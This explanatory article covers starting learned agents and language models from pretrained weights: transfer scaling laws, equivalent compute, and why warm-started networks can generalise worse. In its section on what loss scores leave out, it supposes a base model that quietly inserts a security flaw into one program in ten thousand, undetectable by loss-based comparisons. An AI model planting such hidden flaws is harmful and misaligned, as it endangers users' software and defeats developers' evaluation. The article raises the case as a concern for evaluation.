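# Starting learned agents from pretrained models instead of from scratch

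## What it means to start from a trained model

A learning agent is a program that chooses actions based on its training instead of hand-written rules. Most agents people use in 2026 began as models trained for another task. Coding assistants began as language models trained to predict text, and many robot controllers began as networks that relate images to words. Training that begins from weights set by earlier training is called a *warm start*, while *training from scratch* begins from random weights.

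### Weights, random and trained

A neural network uses a long sequence of simple arithmetic to turn input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a probability for each possible label or next word. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, then adds up the products and passes on the sums, usually after a small adjustment such as setting negative values to zero. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, describes weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output. It distinguishes pretrained weights from intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) and from the weights of fine-tuned models.

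Before training, software sets a network's weights to random values, usually drawn from a narrow range around zero. If the weights all started at the same value, every unit in a layer would compute the same thing, receive the same correction and stay identical to the others. The untrained network has the same architecture as the finished one but none of its abilities. A language model in this state assigns almost equal probability to every token in its vocabulary.

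Training changes the weights in small steps. The software measures how wrong the output is (the loss, $L$) and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If $\theta$ stands for all the weights together and $\eta$ for the size of a step, the basic rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The rule does not depend on where $\theta_0$ came from. Training from scratch draws it at random, while a warm start takes it from the end of an earlier run. This is the only formal difference, and it matters because data and computing time are limited and different runs can end in different places. The starting point therefore affects how far a run gets within those limits and which of many possible solutions it reaches.

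### Policies, rewards and critics

Unlike an image classifier, an agent takes actions that change what it faces next. In the standard framework, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent receives observations from an environment and uses a policy to choose each action. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines a policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability for each possible action. The policy in that paper, OpenAI Five, was a network of about 159 million weights that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2.

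A reward is a number that scores what the agent does. OpenAI Five's reward covered winning, but also intermediate events such as characters dying and resources coming in. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that improve a policy from such scores: the agent tries things, and training raises the probability of the actions that turned out well. In Murphy's notation the aim is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward from the starting state $s_0$,

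$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right],$$

where $R(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$.

The quantity $V_\pi$ is called the value function. It can't be measured directly in a given situation because it depends on everything that happens afterwards, and a game of Dota 2 lasts roughly 20,000 steps. A *critic* is a network that estimates this value, either for a situation or for a particular action in that situation. In one method that *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compares, a robot's policy proposes several candidate actions, the critic scores each one, and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. This changes the robot's behaviour without changing the policy's weights.

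### The stages of training

Language models are trained in stages. The first and broadest is *pretraining*, in which the model usually learns to make predictions on an enormous general dataset. This stage produces a *base model* and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The last stage, *post-training*, shapes the model's behaviour by training it to imitate chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning) or by reinforcement learning.

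Many developers now insert *continued pretraining*, also called mid-training, between the two. The term has no settled definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes more specialised data, such as code and mathematics, into general text. Each stage normally uses less data than the one before. For the 32-billion-weight model in *Olmo 3* (2025), pretraining used about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and each mid-training run used 100 billion.

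A compact notation in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) makes the order plain:

$$M_{\mathrm{post}}[M_{\mathrm{mid}}[M_{\mathrm{pre}}[M_{\mathrm{rand}}]]].$$

A model is trained in stages, and only the first, pretraining, starts from scratch with random weights. Every later stage is a warm start, meaning that it begins with the weights from the stage before, even when one company does all the work. A team that downloads someone else's base model starts after pretraining.

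### Which parts can be reused

In *Experience-Efficient Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Pre-Training*, Yang (2025) lists four reusable parts, drawn from an earlier survey: an encoder, a policy, a value function and a model of the environment. In 2026, practitioners also reuse whole language models.

An encoder turns raw input into a shorter list of numbers, called features, for later parts of the system to use. The robot system in *RoboJEPA* (2026) reuses a visual encoder called V-JEPA and trains only the part built on top of it. Because this new part predicts features instead of pixels, the developers could scale it to billions of weights without having to generate an image at every step.

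A model of the environment, or world model, predicts what will follow from an action. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained one on recordings of people steering a table-top robot arm by remote control, then used it to plan actions in new environments. The planner predicts the outcomes of many action sequences and compares each outcome with a picture of the goal. The robot executes the first action of the best sequence, and the planner starts again.

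OpenAI Five is the standard example of a reused policy. Over ten months, the publisher of Dota 2 changed the game, and Berner and colleagues changed the system's observations and network. They transferred the trained weights across such changes more than twenty times, including to a new version of the game eight days before the system beat the world champions.

Critics are harder to reuse than policies. A critic's estimates are tied to one reward and to the policy that was collecting it, so a change in either can make them wrong. Reuse can work when the task stays the same. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, reloaded networks that estimate action values in Atari games and, with a lower learning rate, got scores 50% higher after one million more frames of play. Yang moved a policy from a simulated pendulum to other simulated bodies but discarded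 the old value network because each task defines reward differently. A critic can also inherit general knowledge without inheriting value estimates. In *Le Critique* (2026), the critic starts as a copy of the language model under training, with a new, randomly initialized output layer. The paper also raises the possibility of pretraining critics once and sharing them across many runs, which would spread the compute for pretraining among them.

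The largest part anyone reuses is an entire language model. For example, the company behind the code editor Cursor built its coding agent on Kimi K2.5, an existing model with 1.04 trillion weights (*Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026).

### Copying, freezing and distilling

The most common way to reuse a network is to copy its weights and keep training, which is called *fine-tuning*. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) describe the usual approach in image recognition, which is to copy only the first few layers, initialize the rest randomly and train on the new task. Some developers train the copied weights more slowly than the new ones. For example, Yang set the learning rate for the copied part to a third of the rate for the new layers when the new task was a double pendulum, which was closely related to the old task.

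Alternatively, the developer can freeze the copied weights and train only the new parts around them. Freezing takes less computation and protects against overfitting, where a large network memorises a small dataset instead of learning general patterns. But it can also hurt performance. Yosinski and colleagues took a trained eight-layer network, froze its lower layers, reinitialised the upper ones at random and retrained those on the *same* task. When they split the network around the fourth or fifth layer, it performed worse than the original. Units in neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during joint training, and retraining only the upper layers did not recover that arrangement. The drop in performance disappeared when all the layers were trained.

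*Distillation* copies no weights at all. A new network, the student, trains on the outputs of an old one, the teacher. The glossary in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) separates two senses of the word. In the broad sense the student trains on anything a stronger model has produced, such as written answers. In the narrow and older sense the student matches the teacher's probabilities, typically by minimising

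$$-\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x)\, \log p_{\text{student}}(v \mid x)$$

over the possible next tokens $v$ after a text $x$. The narrow version carries more information per example, since it includes how probable the teacher found every alternative. The broad version needs only the text, so it works on models whose weights are secret.

Distillation also lets the developer change the architecture. Agarwal and colleagues cite a project that trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, where the developers used distillation to move trained policies into redesigned networks. But distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability, and in current practice it rarely replaces copying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, mentions strong results from as few as 1,000 teacher-written examples, but those examples were used to fine-tune a student that was already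 a trained model.

### From image features to agents

The modern practice took hold in computer vision. Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), in *DeCAF*, trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, then froze its weights and fed its features to simple classifiers for other tasks. On a standard test with 101 object categories and 30 training images for each, this reached 86.9% accuracy. The best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features, had reached 84.3%, and a small network trained without ImageNet reached 65.5%. They also released the weights so that others could skip the ImageNet training. Within months, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, took the same approach with a different public network and beat highly tuned specialist systems across a range of recognition tasks.

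Game-playing agents came next, such as AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016. Its policy was first trained to imitate human games and then improved by reinforcement learning, though its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random weights. Language models then became the usual starting point for agents that work in software. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) traces the steps by which the change came to robotics. Language models first chose among skills that a robot already had, and later wrote programs to control it. Vision-language-action models started with weights from networks trained on images and text, and learned to act from robot data. In 2026 evaluators had two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, issue low-level robot commands directly, without changing the models' weights. It is unknown whether the general training of those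 models had included robot data.

Cost explains most of this history. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading general-purpose system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller projects publish breakdowns of their spending. The model in *EngGPT2* (2026) took about 250,000 chip-hours, at an estimated cost of €500,000. Pretraining used 235,000 of those hours and post-training about 4,000. The split was less extreme for Olmo 3, which cost $2.75 million in total. Pretraining, mid-training and long-text training together took about 47 days, and post-training took 9. In both cases, a team that started from the finished base model would avoid the larger expense.

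The saving may be shrinking as a share of the total cost, because developers now spend more on the later stages. After the first Olmo 3 release, its developers ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, adding about 113,000 chip-hours, or 8% of the original total. Reuse also saves time. Berner and colleagues called retraining after each change "prohibitive (in time and money)", and with eight days left before a match, they would not have had time to retrain on any budget.

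### Two assumptions

A warm start makes sense only if what a model learned on one task is useful on another. Yosinski and colleagues tested this by splitting ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves. They trained a network on one half, copied some of its layers into a new network and trained that on the other half. The new networks were more accurate than networks trained on the second half alone, by 1.6% on average. Longer training does not explain the gain, because networks that restarted from weights learned on their own half and trained equally long did not show it. But two random halves of one photo collection are about as similar as two tasks can be. When the researchers put man-made objects in one half and natural ones in the other, the features transferred less well, although even features from a distant task could be better than random ones. The tasks differ much more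 than in either split when a model trained to predict web text is used to repair software, or one trained on captioned pictures is used to move an arm.

The other assumption, which gets less attention, is that whatever else the old network learned is harmless or that later training can change it. A developer who copies a base model for its knowledge of programming also copies all its other tendencies. The ImageNet experiment suggests that these may persist, since the first half of the data still had a measurable influence after 450,000 further training steps on the second half. That influence raised accuracy, but nothing in the training rule ensures that only useful influences persist.

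Often the developer cannot look up what the pretrained model was trained on. The *Olmo 3* paper points out that the leading open work on reinforcement learning for reasoning builds on models whose pretraining data is undisclosed. It adds that if the test questions were already in a base model's training data, rewards unrelated to the right answer can improve its score as much as correct ones do. An experimenter who cannot check the data could then easily credit reinforcement learning with an ability the base model already had.

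## What the copied weights carry, and how the benefit is measured

Yosinski and colleagues measured a 1.6% gain from transferring weights between two halves of ImageNet, which shows that something useful carries over to a new task but not what it is. A network trained on photographs has learned to detect parts of objects, but also simpler facts, such as how bright a typical pixel is and how closely neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Either kind of knowledge could help with new images.

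### Features and low-level statistics

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found a way to separate the two. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on other collections of images, after cutting each image into equal blocks and shuffling them. This breaks up shapes: a large block may still contain a whole wheel or eye, but a small one contains only specks of colour. The overall mix of colours and brightness stays the same because shuffling only moves pixels. If pretraining helped only through the reuse of shape detectors, its advantage over random weights should disappear once the blocks are too small to contain a shape.

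The advantage shrank as the blocks got smaller, but some of it remained. The benefit therefore comes partly from reused features and partly from familiarity with low-level statistics. These two sources overlap somewhat, because a network's early layers also detect edges and texture inside a block.

Researchers have also studied this question in language models by pretraining them on data that has structure but no meaning. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) uses data from neural cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which a small neural network sets each cell's next state from the current states of its neighbours. The language model first learns to predict how these grids develop, then goes through ordinary pretraining on text. Although the grids contain no words or facts about the world, this extra stage improved perplexity (a measure of the model's uncertainty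 about the next token) by up to 6% and sped up convergence by up to 1.6 times. It also worked better than an extra first stage on natural text.

Other artificial data has similar effects. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) cites a model with a billion weights that trained first on formal languages, which are strings built by strict rules, such as correctly nested brackets. The model then needed 33% fewer tokens to match the final loss of one that skipped this stage. In another project the paper cites, models that trained first on data from simple algorithms reached the same loss with 55–86% of the original data.

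A plausible reason is that predicting a closing bracket requires the model to keep track of what opened earlier, and predicting ordinary text often requires the same. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) suggests that such data could give a model reasoning mechanisms that are separate from any particular knowledge. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), copying only certain layers from the artificial stage sometimes helped more than copying the whole network, which hints at where those mechanisms sit. These gains are modest, though, and a base model trained on trillions of tokens of real text carries much more than bracket-matching.

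### One region of the loss landscape

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang also asked where fine-tuning moves the copied weights. Researchers often picture training as downhill movement over a *loss landscape*, in which each location is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. A *basin* is a low region in which the weights can change without the loss rising much. This picture has only two horizontal dimensions, while a real network has millions or billions, so intuitions about hills and valleys are only a rough guide.

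There is a simple test of whether two trained networks share a basin. The experimenter blends their weights,

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B,$$

and measures the loss of the blended network as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, no ridge separates the two networks along the straight line between them. Networks fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights passed this test. They were also close together in their weights and computed similar features. Networks trained from different random weights had a ridge between them. So pretraining had already settled which basin the network would end up in, and fine-tuning only moved it around inside.

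Part of that ridge comes from the arbitrary order of the units in each layer. If two units in a layer swap places along with their connections, the network's weights are arranged differently but it computes exactly the same outputs. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (Chijiwa, 2023) reviews evidence that reordering one network's units can sometimes remove the ridge between two independent runs. Chijiwa then used such reorderings to apply the weight changes from one training run to a different starting point. The resulting networks had some accuracy before any training of their own, and further training improved them faster than training from scratch. In one test, the original run had started from pretrained weights that generalised poorly. When Chijiwa applied its changes to better pretrained weights, the resulting network also generalised better, an improvement that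 came from the new starting weights rather than the transferred changes.

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that large language models also have basins, which emerge during pretraining and keep widening, possibly even after the loss has almost stopped improving. A model in a wide basin can absorb changes to its weights without losing what it has learned. Models that tolerated random noise in their weights also kept more of their earlier abilities after fine-tuning, whichever dataset was used. Models forgot more when the new data differed more from the old, which suggests that fine-tuned models tend to stay in the shared basin, but that this depends on how far the new task moves their weights.

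### Effective data transferred

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) proposed measuring the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data. They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of Python code, starting some from random weights and others from weights pretrained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they measured the loss on unseen code and worked out how much Python a model of the same size would need to reach that loss from scratch. The *effective data transferred*, $D_T$, is that amount minus the Python the pretrained model actually trained on, which gives the extra task data that pretraining replaced.

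When Python was scarce, a simple power law fitted the results:

$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}.$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from text to Python, the fitted constants are $k = 1.9\times10^4$, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$.

Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, which is roughly the length of a short novel. Then $(3\times10^5)^{0.18} \approx 9.7$ and $(4\times10^7)^{0.38} \approx 774$, so

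$$D_T \approx 1.9\times10^4 \times 9.7 \times 774 \approx 1.4\times10^8.$$

The law implies that pretraining was worth about 140 million characters of Python, or roughly 475 times as much as the model received. Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times for the same case from their measured curves. Rounding in the published constants explains only a small part of the difference. The law summarises runs that span four orders of magnitude in model size and three in data, and it can be off by a factor of two at a single point.

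Given these exponents, collecting ten times as much Python increases $D_T$ by only half, so the benefit falls from 475 times the real data to about 72 times. If the model instead has ten times as many weights and the dataset stays at 300,000 characters, the benefit rises to about 1,140 times. Since $\beta$ is roughly twice $\alpha$, making the model ten times larger increases $D_T$ about as much as collecting a hundred times more Python. Models trained from scratch on a small dataset stopped benefiting from extra weights beyond a certain size.

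Hernandez and colleagues interpret $\alpha$ as a measure of how close two kinds of data are, with smaller values for closer pairs. When they repeated the experiment with models pretrained on an equal mix of text and non-Python code, $\alpha$ fell to 0.096, $k$ rose to $2.1\times10^5$, and $\beta$ did not change. In the worked example, the mixture multiplies the transferred data by a little under four. The researchers were surprised that code in other languages did not help more.

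The web text may already have contained some Python, in which case the apparent transfer would be ordinary learning from those examples. Before any fine-tuning, the larger models predicted Python about as well as if it had made up 0.3% of their pretraining text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore added that much real Python to the pretraining data. If hidden Python explained the whole effect, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose 4.5 times, so most of the effect they had measured came from the text itself.

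The law holds only when the task data is at most a tenth of what a model would need to come within 1% of its best possible loss. Outside that range, pretraining even hurt small models that had plenty of Python data, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. All their models were transformers predicting the next token, and Python was the only target. They did not test reinforcement learning, so a developer who warm-starts an agent's policy can't apply the formula directly.

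### How much depends on the pair of tasks

Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, tried more targets. He fine-tuned a language model with 2.8 billion weights, starting from 15 checkpoints saved during its pretraining, on small samples from five datasets. These were invented biographies, recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, company emails and the genome of a house cat. To the 750 runs he fitted a formula from earlier work on images,

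$$L(p,f) = \left(A\,p^{-\alpha} + G\right) f^{-\beta} + E,$$

in which $p$ counts pretraining steps, $f$ is the amount of fine-tuning data and $E$ is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The exponents here are new ones, unrelated to those of Hernandez and colleagues. $G$ is the *transfer gap*, the part of the bracket that remains even after unlimited pretraining.

The gap was 0.17 for the mathematics papers and 2.57 for the invented biographies. After the full 143,000 steps of pretraining, the term $A\,p^{-\alpha}$ has fallen to about 0.04 for the mathematics papers and 0.05 for the biographies. More pretraining of the same kind could therefore shrink the bracket by at most about 20% for the mathematics papers and 2% for the biographies, so collecting more biographies is a better way to improve a model of them than further pretraining.

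The gap can be small even when two kinds of data are not alike. The cat genome had a gap of only 0.55, although DNA has little in common with English. Barnett's explanation is that such a model can detect almost no pattern in a genome, so there is little to learn from it and little that pretraining could fail to teach.

The two laws also disagree about how the multiplier changes as task data accumulates. Under the law of Hernandez and colleagues it shrinks quickly, while Barnett's formula implies that pretraining multiplies the task data by the same factor however much there is. They can't both hold over a wide range of dataset sizes. Barnett studied one model size and small samples, so his formula is riskier to extrapolate to large datasets.

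Pretraining on one kind of data can also help with a second kind more than the second helps with the first. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) estimates how much each kind of scan helps with every other kind, then divides a fixed pretraining budget accordingly. With a budget of 50,000, the average loss was 0.045, against 0.080 for a division that ignored transfer between kinds of scan. Dividing the budget well depended largely on allocating some of it directly to scans that other kinds did little to help. For one type of PET scan, the loss was a third of what it was when each kind received a share in proportion to its data. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) studies how the variety of pretraining data in particle physics, and its closeness to the final task, change the exponents of the scaling law.

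### Counting the head start in compute

It is natural to measure the benefit of copied weights by how much data they save when examples are scarce. If a program can generate endless examples, computation is the limiting resource, so measuring how much computation the weights save is more useful.

Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of starting from pretrained weights directly in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*. They trained two models from their released weights and again from random weights, tuning the learning rate separately for each. The models read a set of premises and had to name the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. Training began with easy problems and moved to harder ones each time accuracy reached 98%. Difficulty was defined by lookahead, the number of steps a model must search ahead to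 tell the right move from a wrong one.

Starting from random weights, Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 23 and Qwen3-0.6B reached 35 with $1.5\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Starting from pretrained weights, they reached the same lookaheads with about 53 and 117 times less computation, respectively. Later checkpoints from Pythia's pretraining also needed less computation to advance than earlier ones. The problems use made-up words such as "zorbi" for properties, so factual knowledge can't have contributed much. However, the sentences are still in English, which a randomly initialized model must first learn to read.

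The ratios leave out the computation used for pretraining. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Pythia's pretraining on about 300 billion tokens took around $2.5\times10^{21}$ operations, more than the comparison's whole compute budget. Anyone who downloads the weights still saves computation, but the saving on this one task, at a lookahead of 23, would have been smaller than the computation used for pretraining.

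Pretraining may also raise the level a model can eventually reach. The curve fitted to Qwen3-0.6B levels off at a lookahead of about 324 when training starts from pretrained weights and 120 when it starts from random ones. Both ceilings are extrapolations, and they depend on this training method as much as on the model.

Training a large model twice just to measure its head start is expensive. Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, estimate it from a single loss measurement instead. They first train small models from scratch on the new data and fit a curve that relates loss to compute, $L(C) = L_0 + aC^{-\gamma}$, where $L_0$ is the loss that remains however long training lasts. Then they measure the loss $L_{\text{init}}$ of the existing checkpoint on the same data and read the curve backwards:

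$$C_{\text{pre}} = \left(\frac{a}{L_{\text{init}} - L_0}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

Zhou and colleagues define the *equivalent pre-training compute*, $C_{\text{pre}}$, as the compute that training from scratch on the new data would need to match the checkpoint's current loss. They add the compute planned for continued pretraining and use the total to predict a suitable learning rate and batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update).

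Their main example is a model with 8 billion weights that had already trained on 6 trillion tokens, which took about $2.9\times10^{23}$ operations by the six-operations rule. Its equivalent compute on a new mixture of web text, mathematics and code was $7.0\times10^{20}$, or about 0.2% of the compute already spent. The planned continuation covered only 55 billion tokens, but its compute was three times the equivalent figure. Taken literally, this means the short continuation would count for more than everything the model had learned before, which is hard to believe. The curve comes from models with 100 million and 500 million weights, and the result is better understood as a position on that curve than as a measure of what the older training contributed.

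The method works in practice, though the evidence for the exact figure is thin. Settings that ignored the head start lowered the 8-billion-weight model's average benchmark score by 0.9 points. Settings based on the full, undiscounted compute lowered it by only 0.2 points, and lowered a second model's score by 0.1. Counting some head start clearly matters, but the precise amount seems to matter much less. Zhou and colleagues caution that the method may need refitting for narrow subjects and for models of 70 billion weights or more.

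### What a loss score leaves out

Effective data and equivalent compute are both calculated from the loss on the new data, which is an imperfect guide to skill. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) notes that pretraining loss does not always predict performance on later tasks, and that each dataset has its own slope and floor. A lower loss can therefore mean different things on different datasets.

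The larger omission is everything outside the new task. When Huang and colleagues trained a third model on their proofs, they drew 6% of its examples from general instructions so that it would not forget how to follow them, then tested it on eight benchmarks of language understanding. Its average score was slightly higher than before. But those benchmarks also measure ability, and give little information about what a model tends to do when it has several options.

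Two base models with the same loss on the same data have the same equivalent compute, whatever else their weights contain. If they are also the same size and reach the same loss after fine-tuning on the same examples, their effective data transferred is also the same. If one of them inserted a particular security flaw into one program out of ten thousand, the effect on its loss, averaged over billions of characters of Python, would be too small to notice. A developer who compared the two models by either measure would have no reason to prefer the safer one.

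## Why a warm-started network can learn less well

Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining could hurt small models that had plenty of Python to learn from. Their pretraining data was different in kind from the Python and may have interfered with learning it, but a warm start can also do harm when all the data comes from one source. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an image classifier on a random half of a dataset until it stopped improving, and then on the whole dataset. They compared it with a classifier of the same design trained on the whole dataset from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started one did worse on new images.

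### The size of the gap

The experiment used three sets of small colour images: CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of object; CIFAR-100, which has a hundred; and SVHN, which shows house numbers. The table gives the percentage of held-out images that ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Half the data only | Warm start, then all data | Random start, all data |
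|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.5 | 35.0 | 41.4 |
| SVHN | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 |

Training on the second half of CIFAR-10 improved the warm-started network by 3.9 points. But a network trained from scratch on all the data scored 7.5 points higher than the one trained on only the first half, so the warm start lost about half of the possible gain. ResNet-18 lost almost nothing from warm starting on the easier SVHN images. Logistic regression, a one-layer model, lost less than a point on every dataset. Its loss landscape has no separate basins, so the starting point matters little.

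In a second experiment, Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and trained to convergence after each addition. The warm-started network trained much faster than one restarted from random weights each time, but its accuracy fell further behind as the data grew. Stopping the first round of training early did not prevent the loss of accuracy, since a few epochs (passes through the data) on half the images were enough to cause it.

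The experiments also covered every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so training had apparently removed most of the benefit of the warm start along with the harm.

Pretraining can still help when task data is scarce. When Ash and Adams pretrained on one image collection and moved to another, the warm start often helped as long as the new dataset was small. With enough new data, starting from random weights frequently gave better results. For some dissimilar pairs of collections, random weights were better at every dataset size.

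### Proposed causes

Researchers call a trained network's reduced ability to learn new data well *loss of plasticity*. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) reviews several explanations, the simplest of which is that some units become inactive. A common kind of unit, the ReLU, outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If the input is negative for every example, the output is always zero, so the gradient is also zero and training can no longer adjust the unit's weights. Having many inactive units effectively makes the network smaller.

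Weights also tend to grow during training, and a step of a given size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion than a small one. Large weights make the outputs more extreme, and when a classifier gives the correct answer a probability near 1, the gradient from that example is close to zero.

Another explanation is that features collapse into fewer dimensions. A layer with 500 units could compute 500 independent features, but after long training many of its units may rise and fall together. One measure of this is the effective rank,

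$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value of the table of features divided by the sum of all of them. Roughly, $p_i$ is the share of the features' variation that lies along one direction. Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while one share of 97% and three of 1% give about 1.2. A new task that depends on the lost directions will be hard to learn.

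A high effective rank doesn't guarantee that a network can learn a new task, however. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network whose features for $n$ inputs have an effective rank of $n-2$, close to the maximum. The network can't improve at all on a task whose correct answers lie entirely in the two missing directions. With high probability, a sufficiently wide network with random weights removes nearly all of its loss on the same task in one step. The construction is artificial, but it shows that a measure that ignores the new task's labels can miss a complete failure to learn. The paper proposes a measure based on the strength and consistency of the gradient on the new task, which ranked checkpoints more reliably in its tests.

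The remaining explanation is early memorisation. A network that overfits a small first dataset may keep building on the memorised details when more data arrives. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, found evidence for this by varying the first round of training. Smaller first datasets and more random labels, which a network can only memorise, both lowered the final accuracy, even though the second round used the complete dataset with correct labels. A network in reinforcement learning is in a similar position, because it starts with little experience and inaccurate estimates of future reward. Full memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because a few epochs were enough to cause harm in the original experiment.

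### Fitting and generalising

A warm-started network may lose the ability to fit new training data, or it may fit the data but generalise badly. Liu and Mou demonstrated the first problem by training a small network on handwritten digits with random labels and repeatedly replacing the labels with new random ones. After 50 replacements, its accuracy on the training data had dropped from 100% to chance. The networks in the Ash and Adams experiments still fit their training data but generalised badly.

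Lee and colleagues tested whether remedies for the first problem also solve the second. They chose the harshest version of their experiment, in which the first round used 10% of the images and half of the labels were random. The table shows some of the results as percentages. Tiny ImageNet is a collection of images in 200 categories.

| Treatment | CIFAR-10, training images | CIFAR-10, new images | Tiny ImageNet, new images |
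|---|---|---|---|
| Warm start, no remedy | 99.8 | 70.4 | 11.5 |
| Reinitialising inactive units | 99.8 | 68.2 | 11.8 |
| Pulling weights towards their initial values | 99.6 | 70.1 | 12.7 |
| Penalty on large weights | 99.0 | 73.5 | 22.1 |
| Data augmentation | 99.3 | 84.0 | 22.7 |
| Random start | 99.8 | 83.5 | 43.9 |
| Random start with augmentation | 99.4 | 92.4 | 46.3 |

Reviving inactive units made no useful difference, since the network could already fit its training data. Data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images, helps both warm-started and fresh networks on CIFAR-10. It seems to close the gap, but a fresh network that also uses it stays more than eight points ahead. Lee and colleagues also found that neither the size of the weights, the share of active units nor the rank of the features consistently tracked accuracy on new images. These three factors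 may explain why some networks stop fitting new data, but they are poor explanations of why warm-started networks are less accurate on new images.

### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams noticed that in the second round, the gradients from new images were much larger than those from images the network had already learned. Their remedy changes every weight once, just before training on the enlarged dataset:

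$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_i + p_i, \qquad p_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \quad 0<\lambda<1.$$

The first step multiplies the weight by $\lambda$, which shrinks it towards zero, and the second adds a little random noise. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.30, and the noise might move it to 0.31. Setting $\lambda = 1$ without noise would be an ordinary warm start, while $\lambda = 0$ would leave only random weights.

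Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident without changing its answers. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies every output score by $\lambda^L$, so the highest score stays highest. Suppose a three-layer network chooses between two labels. For an old image, the correct label scores 6 higher than the other label, so its probability is 99.75%. For a new image, the correct label scores 4 lower, so its probability is 1.8%. The gradient at the output is proportional to one minus the correct label's probability, which is 0.0025 for the old image and 0.98 for the new one, so the new image's gradient is about 400 times as large.

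Setting $\lambda = 0.6$ multiplies the scores by $0.6^3 = 0.216$. The differences become 1.30 and −0.86, the probabilities 78.5% and 29.7%, and the missing probabilities 0.215 and 0.70. The network still gives the same two answers, but the new image now pulls only about three times as hard as the old one. Old and new images can then both shape the solution, much as they would in a fresh network.

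In the experiment that added 1,000 images at a time, $\lambda = 0.6$ with a little noise matched the accuracy of a random restart and trained much faster. Noise alone worked badly. Enough noise to bring accuracy to 54.4%, against 55.2% for fresh networks, raised training time to 165 minutes, against 34. Shrinking only the last layer did not work either. After pretraining on a different image collection, the method did at least as well as the better of the warm and random starts.

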